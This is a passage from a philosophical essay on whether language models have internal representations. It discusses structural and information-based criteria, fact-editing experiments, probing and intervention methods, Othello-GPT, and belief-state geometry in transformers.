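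Tracking, however, is very common. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give the example of a gun's firing pin, whose state reliably depends on the position of the trigger. Hardly anyone would say that the pin represents the trigger. Akagi replies that scientists attribute representations of this sort only to systems they regard as organisms, so the frog would qualify but the gun would not. That may well match how biologists talk, but it is a poor test for artificial networks, because whether a language model has representations would depend on whether people are willing to see it as something like an organism.

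The rev counter suggests a better reply. A firing pin does its job by striking the cartridge hard, and would do it equally well if something other than the trigger released it. A state that is useful because of what it tracks, like the pulses behind the rev counter, has a much better claim to be a representation. There is some reason to expect such states in trained networks, because training keeps whatever reduces the error. A unit that tracks French, for example, helps mainly because French words tend to follow French words. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a similar account in 1988. Ramsey thinks Dretske asked the right questions but that his conditions have nothing recognisably representational about them.

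Ramsey prefers structural accounts, on which a state represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. The standard example is the "cognitive map" in a rat's brain. Certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and the strengths of the connections between them correspond to distances on the ground. Lee and Calder give four conditions for a structural representation:

1. Relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the parts of the thing represented.
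2. This correspondence guides what the system does.
3. The system can use it when the thing itself is not acting on it, as a rat does when it plans a route.
4. The system can detect when the correspondence fails, and can then correct it.

It is fairly easy to see what job an internal map does. A rat that has explored the way from its nest to water and from water to food could use the map to find a direct route from nest to food that it has never taken. According to a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey's core argument for model-like states is that treating them as representations explains how the system solves its problems.

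Facchin objected in 2021 that some receptors meet all four conditions. For example, many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends further as the room warms, because one metal expands more than the other. The order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat relies on that match. Facchin argues that some receptors can also work apart from what they track and be sensitive to error. If receptors aren't representations, meeting the four conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

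Lee and Calder consider several replies. One is to look for a fifth condition, though they admit that nobody has a promising candidate. Another is to accept that the few receptors that meet all four conditions really are representations, which would still exclude the firing pin. They also suggest that the difference is one of degree, which seems the best reply. The bend of a strip matches a single quantity, whereas a map of thirty stations captures 435 distances between pairs of them, and people can use it to answer questions its maker never thought about. The drawback is that this reply leaves no sharp line between representations and relays, as Clark and Toribio's continuum already implied.

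Ramsey concluded in 2007, when neural networks were far smaller, that traditional AI programs often contained structural representations but neural networks mostly didn't. On his view, as Sprevak summarises it in a review, researchers could redescribe most of their so-called representations as causal relays or dispositions and carry on in roughly the same way. His conclusion is partly empirical, and checking it requires conditions for representation that an experiment can test.

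### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria of this kind for language models. The vehicle is a pattern of activations, by which Harding means the activations that a network produces at one place for all the inputs in a task. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

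1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, is used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's criteria specify what must be true for this explanation to be right: some activations in BERT must differ between nouns and verbs, later layers must rely on that difference, and the activations for "waltzes" must have led those layers to treat a noun as a verb.

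The usual measure of information here is mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy used in the good regulator theorem, here measures how uncertain X is. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose half of the texts a network reads are French and half are English, so that the uncertainty about the language is 1 bit. A unit is on for 90 percent of the French texts and off for 90 percent of the English ones. Someone who looks at the unit can then guess the language with 90 percent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

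−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the unit were never wrong, and zero if it were on equally often for both languages.

Mutual information can't be enough to make a unit's state a representation. It is symmetrical, so the language carries as much information about the unit as the unit carries about the language, yet nobody thinks that the language represents the unit. It also doesn't depend on which state goes with which language. A unit that was on for 90 percent of the English texts and off for 90 percent of the French ones would carry the same 0.53 bits. To find out whether "on" means French or English, one has to look at what the rest of the network does with it.

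Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar list that applies to any organised physical system. An internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. **Information:** the state carries information about the feature, so their mutual information is above zero.
2. **Exploitability:** the system can use this information. A street map that its owner could only use to soak up spilled milk would fail.
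3. **Behaviour:** using the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in the surroundings don't upset.
4. **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The last condition is meant to avoid counting too many things as representations. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink that was available at the printer's. The driver who uses it does nothing related to ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman considers the four conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. Harding more cautiously regards the three criteria as building blocks that theories of representation can develop in different ways.

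Harding requires that a representation could be wrong, because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman rejects this requirement, replying that accuracy by itself explains neither. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map on which only the highways are right. Whether someone arrives depends on both the map and how they use it. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

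These examples show that error and failure don't always occur together, but they don't show that something incapable of error could be a representation. The map with the wrong side streets is a misrepresentation even if the driver never notices. The argument about knowledge isn't convincing either. Someone who knows the shop is open is in a state that would have been mistaken if the shop had closed early, although we wouldn't then have called it knowledge. Ramsey thinks the ordinary concept of representation includes the possibility of misrepresentation, and that a technical notion without it would be a notion of something else. Harding's requirement is also quite weak, since error need only be possible.

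Yetman's other departure is more persuasive. By Harding's criteria, a pattern represents a property relative to a particular task. This suits experimenters, who always have to test a network on some task. But a person's map of Toronto should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, and a separate verdict for each trip would miss this. Yetman therefore relates the representation to a range of behaviour, which makes the claim harder to establish. If a state guides a network when it translates but makes no difference when it summarises, Harding can report both results as they stand, while Yetman has to decide whether the behaviour is robust enough. Yetman admits that there is no universal threshold for this.

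### The governor and the thermostat

Harding's and Yetman's lists can both be applied fairly easily to a steam engine's governor, although neither was written for that purpose. The governor meets all three of Harding's criteria because the angle of its arms carries information about the engine's speed, the valve uses this information, and the angle is briefly wrong after a sudden change of load. It seems to meet Yetman's conditions as well, because the arms are part of the mechanism that keeps the speed steady under a range of loads.

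Yetman distinguishes feedback loops that continuously control some quantity (citing van Gelder) from cases in which an organism forms internal proxies and processes them over time. Only the proxies are supposed to be representations, so it is awkward for Yetman that none of the four conditions excludes the feedback loops.

The thermostat also meets Yetman's conditions. The bend of its strip carries information about the room's temperature, the switch uses this information, and the heating keeps the room comfortable in all sorts of weather. If the afternoon sun falls on the thermostat, the strip bends as it would in a warm room, and the heating goes off even though the room is cold. Even the firing pin may meet the conditions, since a gun goes off reliably when somebody pulls the trigger and the pin's movement is part of the reason. Yetman could insist that the gun doesn't use the pin's movement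 as information, but the conditions were supposed to help us decide whether it does.

Adding Haugeland's requirement that the thing represented isn't always present would exclude the governor and the thermostat, but it may exclude too much in neural networks. A unit that tracks the language of a text would fail for the same reason as the governor, because the text is in the prompt the whole time. It seems better to accept that the two lists test for a fairly thin kind of representation and are useful mainly for ruling out states the system doesn't use. Removing the attention heads that picked out the main auxiliary left the answers unchanged, so those heads would fail Harding's second criterion and Yetman's fourth condition unless another part of the network had taken over their function.

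Goals need a different test, because a goal isn't wrong when the world fails to match it. Ward (2026) suggests that a goal-like state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. The dial on an ordinary thermostat seems to fail this test, since it can only change when the heating goes on and off. A plan for a beach holiday passes easily, because it can lead someone to buy a train ticket if the airline goes bankrupt.

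### Knowledge that isn't in the prompt

The candidates so far have been states that change with the situation, but much of the information a language model uses is stored in its weights, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next. When someone asks it which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the word "Paris" is not in the prompt. The network computes its answer from the prompt and the weights, so the information must come from the weights. It doesn't follow that the weights represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, as the case of the robot with a list of first moves showed.

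In 1978, Daniel Dennett recounted a complaint by the designer of a chess program that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because it predicted how the rival would play, but no line of the rival's code contained such a rule or anything like it. The early queen moves resulted from the combined effect of many instructions about other matters.

Some philosophers would say that the program represents its rule "tacitly", in its dispositions. In *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) rejects this family of views, which has become more important with the rise of neural networks. If a disposition were enough for representation, every object would represent everything it tends to do. A wine glass, for example, is disposed to break when dropped, but it contains no instruction to break.

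Facchin argues that weights don't qualify as representations on either of the main accounts. They can't be trackers, because they stay fixed while the network runs and so don't respond to the input. They also don't share the structure of what they are supposed to represent. That would require a nearly one-to-one match between parts of the representation and the things represented, but each weight contributes to many items and each item depends on many weights.

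The first point is partly right, as the formula for mutual information shows. A quantity that never changes has zero entropy, so across all the prompts that one network receives, its weights carry no information about anything. But this depends on which cases one compares. Suppose that half of a thousand networks learn from texts in which a town's mayor is called Ada, and the other half from texts in which the mayor is called Ben. Across the thousand networks, the weights can carry one bit of information about the mayor's name. Because weights are fixed, they don't track the prompt, but they could still represent in some other way, just as a printed map represents the hills without changing while a hiker walks. Yetman allows that a set of weight values could be the state under investigation, whereas Harding considers only activations.

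### Many facts in the same weights

Facchin's second point was already central to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge whether sixteen simple statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true, then trained another on the same statements plus one more. No identifiable part of the second network held the extra fact, because its weights as a whole were different. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate things, so we can say that someone took an umbrella because they believed it would rain, and that their belief about dogs had nothing to do with it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced an answer in such a network, since all of them are at work every time. In 1991, van Gelder called this kind of storage "superposed", meaning that the same resources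 hold several items at once. Stich later restated the conclusion more narrowly, as a conflict between certain network models of memory and the common-sense idea of belief.

The arithmetic of a very small case shows that superposed items can still be separate in one sense. Take a unit with two inputs and weights of 3 and 1. When it receives the code (1, 1) it gives 3 + 1 = 4, and when it receives (1, −1) it gives 3 − 1 = 2. Both weights are involved in both answers. But the pair of weights is also a sum of two patterns:

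(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The pattern (2, 2) gives 4 for the code (1, 1) and 0 for the code (1, −1). The pattern (1, −1) gives 0 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). The weights are the sum of the two patterns, 3 and 1. Replacing (2, 2) with (3, 3) changes the answer to (1, 1) from 4 to 6. Both weights change, to 4 and 2, but the answer to (1, −1) is still 2.

Items may correspond one-to-one with *patterns* of weights even when they don't correspond one-to-one with single weights. So we can't conclude from shared weights that nothing in the network corresponds to a particular fact. In *How do connectionist networks compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2006) had already argued that weights can represent, based on their analysis of the weight configurations of several simulated networks.

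The example also shows two limits. First, the split into (2, 2) and (1, −1) depends on the codes used for the questions. The numbers 3 and 1 alone could be split in infinitely many ways. So if the weights hold separate facts, they do so only in combination with the parts of the network that encode the questions. Second, two weights allow only two mutually perpendicular codes. If the unit also had to respond to the code (1, 0), changing the first item would have changed that response from 3 to 4. A network that stores more items than it has perpendicular directions can't avoid some such interference.

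### Editing a single fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried something similar on real language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continued with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave that answer. They then put back the original activations at one layer and word position at a time to see which ones restored it. They found an effect close to the output, as one would expect, and another in the middle layers, at the last piece of the tower's name.

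They treated a table of weights in one of these middle layers as a store in which the code for a subject retrieves facts about it, and changed the table so that the code for the Eiffel Tower retrieved Rome. The calculation is a larger version of the one that turned (3, 1) into (4, 2). In tests of many such edits on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one in about 96 percent of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the edits.

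This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stored facts are too entangled to separate, but it doesn't show that the researchers had found where the model stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues compared how strongly the noise test pointed to each layer with how well edits to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where the test had not located the fact.

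An edit to a language model may override a fact without rewriting it. Dennett's example of a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early helps to explain how. A designer could have stopped this by adding a line of code that kept the queen at home for the first ten moves, but that would not show that the code had contained a rule about early queens where the new line went in.

Testing how far the consequences of an edit spread is more informative. Yetman contrasts representation with table look-up, in which a system retrieves the answer stored for an input. A tower's location is an arbitrary fact that a model has to memorise, so recalling it could be no more than look-up. We would have more reason to call a stored state a representation if the model used that one state to answer many different questions. Someone who became convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect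 to need euros and Italian there, and would no longer look for it from a boat on the Seine.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues found that when the editing methods of the time changed a fact in a model, they often failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models could evidently infer many of the consequences, so the problem lay at least partly in what the edits changed. But a flawed edit is weak evidence about how the model stored the original fact. The model may have stored it in several places, each used for different questions, and the edit may have changed only one.

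Later work has made the early success rates look too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues, reports that many tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word while checking its predictions. Without this help, edited models had a success rate of 38.5 percent on ordinary questions, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. After a thousand edits in a row, the methods failed almost completely. AlphaEdit, another method from the same period, deals with interference by allowing only changes at right angles to the codes of facts that should stay the same, as (1, 1) is at right angles to (1, −1). Adding this restriction made several existing methods considerably better at preserving a model's other knowledge.

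These experiments weaken Facchin's argument more than its conclusion. Storing many facts in the same weights doesn't in principle prevent the weights from representing them, since patterns of weights can be separate even when single weights are not. But there is no good evidence that one such pattern guides everything a model does with a fact, so that changing the pattern would change all of it, as redrawing one street on a map changes every route along it. Without that evidence, an opponent can say that the weights only enable the network to *produce* a representation of the tower's location, in its activations, when a question calls for one. On this view, a model that isn't running represents nothing about Paris, much as a person in dreamless sleep has no thought about Paris but will have one if woken and asked.

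## How representations are tested inside language models

Harding's and Yetman's criteria both require an inner state to carry information about something and the network to use that information. Researchers use probes to look for the information and interventions to test whether the network uses it. Most of this work concerns activations, because they change with the input and an experimenter can alter them during a single run.

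### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information out of a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about tense, researchers run thousands of sentences through the network, record the layer's activations, and train the probe to predict the tense from these numbers alone. The network doesn't change while the probe is trained. If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the activations carry information about tense.

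But a powerful probe can learn the task itself. Suppose a layer only copies two inputs, and researchers ask whether it encodes their exclusive-or. A probe with two hidden units can answer correctly in all four cases, but only because the probe, not the network, computes the exclusive-or. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can't do this. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. Yetman adds that if a simple probe can extract some information, the rest of a large network could extract it too.

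Controls help to show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the network's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word a random label and trained the same probe to predict these labels. No network could have learned the labels from ordinary text, so a probe could only succeed by memorising them. Several popular probes did well on this task, which made their success on real grammatical categories less informative. Another control is to train the probe on a network with random weights. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so only the improvement after training reflects what the network learned.

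A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with its target. Yetman describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72 and 97 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct, but it does not make the probes reliable as lie detectors.

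### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights to see how its behaviour changes. If a state represents someone's birth year, changing that state should change what the model writes about when the person was born and leave most of its other output unchanged.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a case in which a probe found information in a form that the model didn't use. They ran the language model Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts that named a person and continued "was born in 19", then trained linear probes to predict the birth year from the activations at the end of the name. Each probe picks out one direction in the space of activations. To test a direction, they took a prompt about someone born in, for example, the 1920s and replaced the activation along that direction with the value from a prompt about someone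 born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should shift toward a later decade.

An ordinary probe fitted the birth years in its training data best, but using it for the swap left the average squared error, measured against the second person's decade, at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights gave a direction that reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction chosen purely for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4.

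The reason lies in how such probes set their weights. One can divide the activations into directions that vary independently of each other across the prompts. The probe's weight on each direction is then

w = c / (v + λ/n)

Here v is the variance of the activations along the direction, c is their covariance with the birth year, n is the number of prompts and λ is the penalty, which is zero for the ordinary probe. Suppose the birth years are rescaled so that their variance is 1. Along one direction, v is 4 and c is 1. Along another, v and c are both 0.0001, so the correlation with birth year is weak enough that it could easily arise by chance in 8,000 prompts. The ordinary probe gives the first direction a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1, so it points mostly along a direction in which the activations barely vary. With the penalty that worked best, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become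 0.19 and 0.00008.

So the model does use information about birth years, but not along the direction that the ordinary probe found. A failed intervention doesn't by itself show that the network ignores the content. Researchers may have picked the wrong vehicle, or a backup mechanism may hide the effect of removing a state that the network normally uses. A successful intervention can also mislead if researchers push activations to values that never occur naturally, because this may activate a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values from real prompts.

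### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of a representation in a transformer uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may change colour many times in one game.

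In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no mention of colours, rules or a board. On new games, the move the network rated most probable was legal 99.99 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent before training.

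To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this withheld a quarter of the game tree. In tests that included all four openings, the new network's top move was still legal 99.98 percent of the time. A look-up table of the training games would have had no entry for any game that opened with C5.

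Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the 27 percent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. On the random network, such probes were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the low error on the trained network can't have come from the probes alone.

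Next, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, whose correct moves the network could not have memorised from training games. For those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

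In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When the researchers trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6 percent. Whether a disc is black is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whether it is white's turn, and a linear probe can't compute exclusive-or. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The earlier researchers had therefore found a real vehicle but described its content in unsuitable terms.

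The ownership of a disc is an abstract target in Clark and Toribio's terms, because many different move lists leave a given square in the opponent's hands and those lists have no simple feature in common. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the transformer doesn't have to remember anything, because every earlier move remains in its input. It does have to work out ownership from those moves, and the interventions show that it uses the result to make its predictions.

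### Many local rules

Researchers disagree about how orderly the network's representation of the board is. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network computes the board with many rules that each cover a few squares. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may not have belonged to the opponent, and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found 610 units that each respond to specific patterns that make one particular move legal.

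Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for units that follow rules about the board. Decision trees up to four yes-or-no questions deep accurately described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. To check that these units matter, the researchers switched off the ones associated with a particular pattern on the board. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell below a tenth of its original value 34 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The units clearly help the network find legal moves, but it often found them with the units switched off, so it must also have other ways of doing so.

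Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the middle of the game, the network often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut would often work. But editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

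Finding many local rules in the network may not be evidence against an internal representation of the board. Readers of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, and even a neat algorithm would look like a collection of local checks once it was spread over many parallel units.

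A more basic reply is that how a network builds a state is a separate question from whether the state stands in for something. A clerk could keep an accurate map of roadworks by applying hundreds of small rules to incoming reports, and drivers could still rely on the map. Many of the units that Lin and colleagues found take the board code as their input, so these local rules depend on that code and are not an alternative to it.

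Recent work also suggests that the board code is more orderly than the rules. The usual linear probes treat it as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) instead uses a probe that learns one code for each square, one for each state, and a single way of combining them. This probe read the board with 99 percent accuracy, using 57 percent as many parameters as the linear probes. Interventions built from the separate parts changed the predicted moves correctly, even when they altered several squares at once. A code that can combine any square with any state seems to be the kind of general scheme that Haugeland's third condition requires.

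Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reproduced the result in seven language models trained on Othello, recovering the board from all of them with up to 99 percent accuracy. The result depends on the training data, however. When Li and colleagues used about 140,000 games between human experts instead of random games, the network's top move was illegal 5 percent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises later tests in which such a network classed a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that led to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

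Cao and colleagues found a weakness in the network trained on random games, too. The total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent by move 58. This is compatible with the well-known figure of 99.99 percent, which counts only the move the network rates highest, but it means that figure overstates how exactly the network follows the rules.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

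The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board. Other experiments use a process whose state can't be known for certain from the input. A simple example would be a machine that is always in one of three states and prints one letter at a time. It prints A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3 with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. After each letter, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. A reader sees only the letters. Mathematicians call this a hidden Markov model.

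The best a reader can do is to keep a list of probabilities for the three states, called a belief. Suppose the reader starts with no idea of the state and the machine prints A. The belief becomes 85, 7.5 and 7.5 percent. The machine may then change state, so before the next letter the belief is about 77, 11 and 11 percent. If the next letter is B, the reader multiplies these numbers by the chance of a B in each state and rescales them so that they add up to one:

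- state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.058, which becomes 36 percent
- state 2: 0.1138 × 0.85 = 0.097, which becomes 59 percent
- state 3: 0.1138 × 0.075 = 0.009, which becomes 5 percent

After B and then A, the first two percentages would be swapped, so counting the letters isn't enough. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different state. The beliefs after every possible sequence, plotted together, form a fractal.

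Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next letter from a process of this kind. They fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to only 20 percent of the sequences still worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every sequence to the middle of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

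This is a direct test of an absent target, since the state of the machine never appears in the input. The letters are traces of the state, as the airport signs were of the cathedral, and the network has to combine them. A belief would also meet Haugeland's third condition, because it belongs to a continuous range of possible beliefs. But it is hard to tell whether the network has a belief about the state or only a prediction about the next letter, because for the three-state machine each belief goes with its own prediction.

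A second process separates beliefs from next-digit predictions. It prints two random digits, each 0 or 1, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the best prediction after the first digit is always the same. The beliefs differ, because the first digit helps determine the third. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's states closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps distinctions that it doesn't need to predict the next digit. These distinctions were spread over several layers and had faded by the last one, where only the prediction matters.

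Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these states, but Emneby and colleagues did, for the three-state machine and with the same trained network. The ordinary probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found hardly changed the output. A probe with a penalty gave a more distorted picture of the triangle, but changing the activations along its directions shifted the predictions nearly as much as the theory requires, with an error about a hundred times smaller than the ordinary probe's. The network therefore does use a state that matches the beliefs, but the directions it uses are not the ones that show the fractal most clearly.

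Emneby and colleagues changed activations at the final step before the output, in the process where belief and prediction go together, so a state that encoded only the next letter's probabilities would have passed the same test. A stronger test would be to alter the network's record of the first digit in the exclusive-or process and see whether its prediction of the third digit changes.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about probes. X trained small transformers on letter sequences generated by processes with four hidden states. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state well, but they did about equally well on untrained transformers. A probe that saw only the last four letters did as well or better, probably because those letters contained most of the relevant evidence. Interventions were more informative. When X replaced an activation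 with one from another sequence, the output changed more if the two sequences seemed to be in different hidden states than if they seemed to be in the same one. This difference was large when the letters were a good guide to the hidden state but almost vanished when they were a poor one.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how networks compute beliefs, and interprets attention as moving information around inside the triangle of beliefs. It also notes that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, develop the same geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to data with several underlying parts. Representing these parts separately would save space. Five independent machines with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while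 five separate beliefs take ten in total.

### Yetman's argument by elimination

Yetman uses Othello-GPT in a more general argument. On this view, a language model's behaviour comes either from processing representations or from looking up memorised answers. A look-up table has no answer for an input that isn't in it, but models succeed on some inputs that they can't have memorised. Yetman concludes that models are probably using representations in those cases, because "there are no other serious contenders in the offing".

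Yetman relies mainly on the Othello network trained without C5 openings and on a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired a colour's name with its code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue (orange is 255, 165, 0). The examples came from one part of the colour spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time.

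The model could have memorised colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. These new pairs are unlikely to appear in any training text, yet the model scored 36 percent. When they paired names and codes at random, which destroyed the relations between colours, it scored 13 percent.

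The comparison between 36 and 13 percent is good evidence that the model was exploiting relations among colours. It is weaker evidence about what went on inside, since the experiment measured only the answers, and the model still failed nearly two times in three. (The scoring was harsh, though. An answer of "wine" for "dark red" would have counted as wrong.)

Some critics reply that language models are more flexible lookup tables, which retrieve the answer stored for the most similar input. Yetman gives the example of a translator that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. The pairs "ki", "it", "tt" and "en" lead to *chaton*, the French word for kitten. The translator also gets "kitty" right, though it has never encountered the word, because "kitty" contains three of these pairs. Yetman argues that such a system still uses representations, since it compares inputs with stored representations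 of their features.

That may be so, but then the representations are of spelling. "Kitchen" also contains "ki", "it" and "en", so the same translator would translate it as if it were "kitten". If fuzzy retrieval counts as representation, it is easier to conclude that models use representations, but we learn less from that conclusion about what they represent.

### Heuristics as a third option

The premise that there are only two options is the weakest part of the argument. A heuristic, or rule of thumb that works in many cases, can handle new inputs without a representation. Yetman accepts this elsewhere in the paper. A driver picking up children from school might get there by taking every right turn, on a route never driven before, without a map on paper or in the head. Yetman therefore denies that any behaviour, however flexible, proves that a system uses representations. This is hard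 to reconcile with an argument that infers representations from success on new cases.

Language models do use heuristics. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed that BERT, when tested on whether one sentence implies another, often predicted that it did if the second contained only words from the first. By that rule, "The cook was thanked by the waiter" implies "The cook thanked the waiter." When the rule applies to ordinary test sentences that were not in BERT's training data, it usually gives the right answer, but it fails badly on sentences designed to expose it.

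A large enough set of simple rules can look like a general ability. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch and colleagues traced how several language models do arithmetic. They found many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. Together these units usually select the right answer, although none of them adds the numbers.

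Yetman replies that whether heuristics count as representations depends on how robust the behaviour is, which varies with the task and the surroundings. This makes the boundary between the options vague and doesn't rule out the third. A bundle of rules can still involve representation, as Othello-GPT illustrates. A model can use hundreds of heuristics to compute a state that much of its later processing relies on, or it can have hundreds that lead separately from input to output. Only the first kind of model involves a stand-in, and success on new inputs doesn't show which kind a model is. The case for a representation in Othello-GPT therefore depends much more on the interventions than on the missing quarter of the game tree.

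### Good performance on poor inner structure

A network can also perform very well without the internal structure one would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' future positions almost perfectly. They then briefly trained it to predict the force acting on each planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples. But its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Different samples of solar systems produced different laws.

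The experiment tests what a network tends to do after a little new training, rather than finding an internal state and changing it. It also doesn't show that the network represents nothing. Kepler could predict where Mars would be decades before Newton explained why, because the shape of the orbit and the way the planet's speed varies along it are enough for prediction. The network may have a state for each planet's ellipse and none for the force. If so, people who said that it "understood gravity" were wrong about what it represented, but perhaps right that it had a representation.

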